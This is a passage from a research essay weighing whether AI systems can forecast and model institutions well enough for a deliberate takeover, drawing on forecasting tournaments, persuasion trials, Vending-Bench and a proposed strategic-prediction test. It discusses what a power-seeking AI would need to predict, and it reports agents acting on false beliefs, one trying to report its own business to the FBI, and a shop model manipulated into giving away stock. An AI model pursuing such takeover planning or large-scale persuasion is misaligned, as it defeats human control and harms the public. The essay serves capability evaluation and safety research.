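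The human forecasts date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how the same people would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that AI is being compared with people who last made forecasts for the comparison two years ago. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, but the institute acknowledges the same weakness and planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

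Tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus avoid this problem because people and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. A score of zero would mean the two teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
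| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April to June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The difference in summer 2026 was far too small to rule out chance, and four of the professionals still beat every individual bot. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) thinks language models are now close to competing with the best human forecasters on social and political questions, after arguing a year earlier that they could not. Bots held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest in August. De Neufville works with a company that makes one of the competing systems.

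Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. The results so far show parity, which is consistent with their prediction but also with AI passing through the human level as it improves. Only later results can distinguish between the two, and a few more seasons of parity would favour Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

### Whose world model makes the forecast

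An AI system can score well on market questions by repeating what other people think. ForecastBench gives every forecaster the market price, which combines many people's knowledge. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters in August 2026 and found that 442 had scored worse than the price they were given. None of the forecasters, including Cassi's system and the median superforecast, had demonstrably beaten the price after a correction for the number of comparisons.

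*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) measures how much information models' forecasts add to the market price. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench from 2024 to 2026, they added almost none where a market was active, and newer models did no better than older ones. Superforecasters added about ten times as much, but that comparison uses only one round of human forecasts.

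A system that reads a prediction market's price is relying on the crowd's global model instead of its own. For ordinary purposes, the forecast is just as useful. An AI planning to seize power could also use public prices to estimate how likely an election result or a war was. But no market would be trading on how the army would react to the AI's secret plan, so the AI would have to predict that itself.

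Leaks can also inflate scores. When researchers test a system on past events, its web searches may turn up articles written afterwards. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, found that claims of parity had not yet been tested rigorously enough to rule out leaks or chance. One system it discusses scored 0.108 against the superforecasters' 0.111 on past questions, but its only test on future events had 64 questions, too few to distinguish its accuracy from the market's. Live tournaments such as Metaculus's avoid leaks because their questions are about events that have not happened yet.

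All of these tournaments also leave out the forecaster's own influence on events. If a bot forecasts a 70 percent chance that a parliament will pass a law, no member changes their vote because of the forecast. An AI trying to control the parliament would have to predict how members would respond to its actions while they tried to work out what the AI wanted.

### Predicting and persuading people

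Social experiments come closer to that, because they measure how people respond to an action. Luke Hewitt, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the materials from 70 American survey experiments and asked it how different groups of participants would answer. From its answers they calculated 476 predicted effects, such as how far reading a certain message would shift support for a policy. The correlation between the predicted and real effects was 0.85, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship, and GPT-4 matched or beat human forecasters. The correlation was about as high for studies that had not been published when the model was trained, so memorization does not explain the accuracy.

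Its predictions were less accurate for a separate group of very large studies, especially field experiments, which measure what people do. Answering a survey has no consequences for the respondent, whereas a soldier who refuses to obey an order can be punished.

Controlled trials of persuasion suggest that a system can influence people with little information about each person. Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) arranged debates among 900 people, some of whom unknowingly faced GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic information about its opponent, such as age and politics, it was the more persuasive debater in 64 percent of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive.

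A much larger study by Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring arguments to the individual made much less difference than training a model to persuade or giving it better instructions. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political issues with one of 19 language models and rated their agreement before and after. Extra training for persuasion raised a model's effect by up to 51 percent, and better instructions raised it by up to 27 percent. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and those claims tended to be less accurate.

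So persuasion at this level is closer to Christiano's example of a system that tries many messages and keeps the ones that work than to a detailed understanding of one person's mind. Such persuasion could swing a close election. But Narayanan and Kapoor's objection about low stakes applies here too, and nobody the participants trusted argued the other side.

### Running a business for a year

A business has to act on its forecasts and bear the consequences. In Vending-Bench, which the company Andon Labs introduced in February 2025, an AI agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine, finding suppliers, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 over five runs, compared with $844 for the one person who played.

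The average doesn't show how badly some runs failed. In several runs an agent wrongly believed that a delivery had arrived, and then misread everything that followed. One agent decided that the business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime. These failures didn't coincide with the agents running out of memory, and a single false belief could last for months of simulated time.

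Later models were steadier. In a second version, which lasts a simulated year, the best average balance rose from about $5,500 in November 2025 to about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs thought a good strategy could earn about $63,000.

In 2025, Anthropic let a Claude model run a real shop in its San Francisco office. The shop lost money, partly because staff talked the model into discounts and it sold metal cubes below cost. A newer version with better tools mostly made a profit by the end of the year. But when journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine, they persuaded the AI to give away its stock, including a games console. The shop's main difficulty was mild, playful opposition from customers, which the simulation had hardly tested. These results are at least ten months old and are weak evidence of what the models of November 2026 would earn.

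### Good predictions from an incoherent model

A system can predict well and still have an incoherent model. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the kind used in language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always proposed a legal next turn and usually found a valid route between two places. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the networks' directions, it included streets that do not exist, some of which passed over others at impossible angles.

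The flaw made no difference until the researchers forced a network off its route. When they did this at about 1 percent of turns, its success rate fell from nearly 100 percent to about 67 percent. Networks trained on random journeys learned a better map and coped better with detours, probably because they had seen more unusual turns.

In 2025, Vafa and other colleagues trained a network on orbits in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' positions accurately. They then adapted it to predict the forces acting on the planets, which should have been easy for a system that had learned Newton's law of gravity. The forces it predicted followed a nonsensical law, which changed when they used a different sample of solar systems. Leading language models of the time also failed to work out Newton's law when given examples of the forces.

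The detour result is the most relevant to catastrophe scenarios. A system with an incoherent world model can carry out a familiar attack, but is likely to fail when defenders force it to depart from the usual steps. It is unclear how often this would happen to an AI system of late 2026, because the taxi and orbit networks were small and learned from one kind of data, while today's agents can look at a real map, run a physics program or test a guess about the law of gravity before relying on it.

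### Where readers of these tests go wrong

Success with feedback is different from foresight, but people who worry about AI often confuse the two. They see a model complete a 27-hour programming task or break into Zero Energy and conclude that it could plan a coup, without mentioning how often it could check its results. One remedy is to delay or remove the feedback and measure how far the score falls. For instance, *HaM-World*'s planner lost most of its score on one task when its actions took effect two steps late.

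Sceptics tend to make the reverse mistake of treating one incoherent map as proof that AI systems in general can't form a coherent model. The taxi study shows that accurate predictions do not guarantee a coherent model. It does not show that every AI lacks one, or that a coherent model is necessary. An example of this mistake is citing a small network trained on taxi routes as evidence of what a system hundreds of thousands of times larger will never do.

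Old scores mislead both sides. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (April 2026) reported a clear human lead on market questions, 80.3 to 75.8 on a scale where higher is better. Three months later, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters. The biology trial with 153 novices is just as likely to be out of date, since it used models from mid-2025. An estimate deserves little weight if it has no date or is based on a model nobody uses any more.

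The public tests also leave out models that companies have not released. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up the company's research, but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers. An outsider who relies on public scores will therefore underestimate what existing models can do.

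The opposite error is to assume that an unreleased model can do anything. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, as in the published trend, a company's internal model that is four months ahead would have a time horizon of roughly 58 hours when the best public model's is 27. That is a large lead in tasks with quick feedback, but the lead in political foresight need not be as large, because progress has been faster in work with checkable answers than elsewhere.

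### Thresholds by domain

The leading AI companies decide which tests to run largely based on their own safety frameworks. In its framework, a company names a field in which a model could do severe harm, describes a dangerous level of ability, and commits to safeguards when a model reaches that level. Anthropic's thresholds for biological weapons and OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity both work this way.

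Dividing the problem by field is practical. Biologists can write a biology test, and a company can respond to the result by filtering biology questions. This approach suits scenarios that require an accurate local model, because the threshold can describe the missing knowledge quite precisely.

A threshold for breadth is harder to write. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 tracked biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI's ability to improve itself. It stopped tracking persuasion and left it to other policies. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a threshold in September 2025 for harmful manipulation, meaning the ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour substantially in high-stakes settings. Its framework also covers reasoning that could help a model evade human control.

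None of those thresholds covered predicting how institutions respond to one another. A model could stay below every threshold and still combine moderate skill in hacking and persuasion with a good sense of politics, and the combination could be more dangerous than any of those abilities alone. Unplanned loss of control fits the frameworks even less well, because it depends on how many organisations delegate decisions, and no test of a single model can measure that.

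The table sets the main demands beside the nearest available measurement.

| Demand | Nearest measurement | Latest result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks with fast feedback | METR's time horizon | Up to 27 hours, November 2026 | Defenders, and mistakes that cannot be undone |
| Work that has to satisfy a stranger | Remote Labor Index | 41.3 percent of projects, November 2026 | What happens after delivery |
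| Breadth | ForecastBench and Metaculus | About level with expert forecasters, July and summer 2026 | The effects of the forecaster's own actions |
| People's response to an action | Predicted survey experiments | Correlation of 0.85, 2024 | Costly choices, and people who adapt |
| Months of connected decisions | Vending-Bench | About $8,000 from $500, February 2026 | Politics, and serious opposition |
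| An opponent who adapts | Payne's simulated crises | Large errors at decisive moments, 2026 | Real people, and more than one opponent |
| Control of many institutions that resist | None | None | Everything |

The argument over deliberate takeover depends mostly on the demand in the last row. Meeting all the demands in the rows above would not add up to meeting that one, just as twenty local models of separate ministries do not make a model of a state.

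### What a test of strategic prediction would measure

Zhu lists evaluating world models for decision-making as an unsolved problem in the field. For takeover scenarios, a useful test would have to measure whether an AI can predict how a group of institutions will respond to its actions while their members try to stop it. Researchers could run such a test safely with volunteers playing the council, banks, unions and newspapers of an invented town. The AI would pursue a harmless aim, such as getting the council to adopt a particular bus route and keep it for several months of game time, and some players would have an incentive to stop it.

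Before each move, the AI would estimate the probability of each main reaction to that move and to the best alternative. In some rounds, the researchers could then choose between the two moves at random, because an AI that always makes its preferred move might succeed for reasons it did not foresee. Comparing its forecasts with the reactions to both moves would show whether it understood the effects of its actions.

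The most informative measurement would be how much the AI depended on feedback. Some groups would let it see reactions every game day, while others would make it commit to a month of moves in advance. If it succeeded in 80 percent of games with daily feedback and 70 percent without, it would have real foresight. If the second figure were 20 percent, it would mainly be good at adjusting its moves in response to reactions. The two results call for different defences. Institutions could slow an AI that relied on feedback by acting less predictably or hiding their reactions, but this would do little against one with real foresight.

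The players would need AI tools of their own, since Barak and Edelman's argument assumes that defenders have them. One baseline should be a team of experienced human politicians given the same role, information and time as the AI. Another would be a simple rule, such as always offering a concession to the most hostile group. If the AI could not beat the rule, its elaborate model of the town would not be helping it.

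Rare reactions would be the hardest to score. If a general strike follows 2 percent of moves, a test with 100 moves has a 13 percent chance of including no strikes, and an AI that gave strikes zero probability would then get a perfect score on them. The researchers would have to start some games in unstable situations, where strikes and mutinies are more common.

Small design choices could decide the result. When Singh changed only how the goal was constructed in the two-room task, one model's success rate on the same episodes fell from 84 to 8 percent. A test of strategy would therefore need several kinds of town and aim, fixed in advance so that nobody could pick the version that gave the answer they wanted.

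The test would also be expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that getting two people to attempt each of 50 software tasks of 32 hours would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist time and could easily cost more than $1 million. A single game with 20 volunteers playing for 40 hours each would take 800 hours of their time, and 30 games would take 24,000. AI players would be much cheaper, but a system that learned to predict them might only have learned how language models behave. Records of the games would also be good training material for the ability the test is meant to detect, so whoever ran it would have to keep them away from developers.
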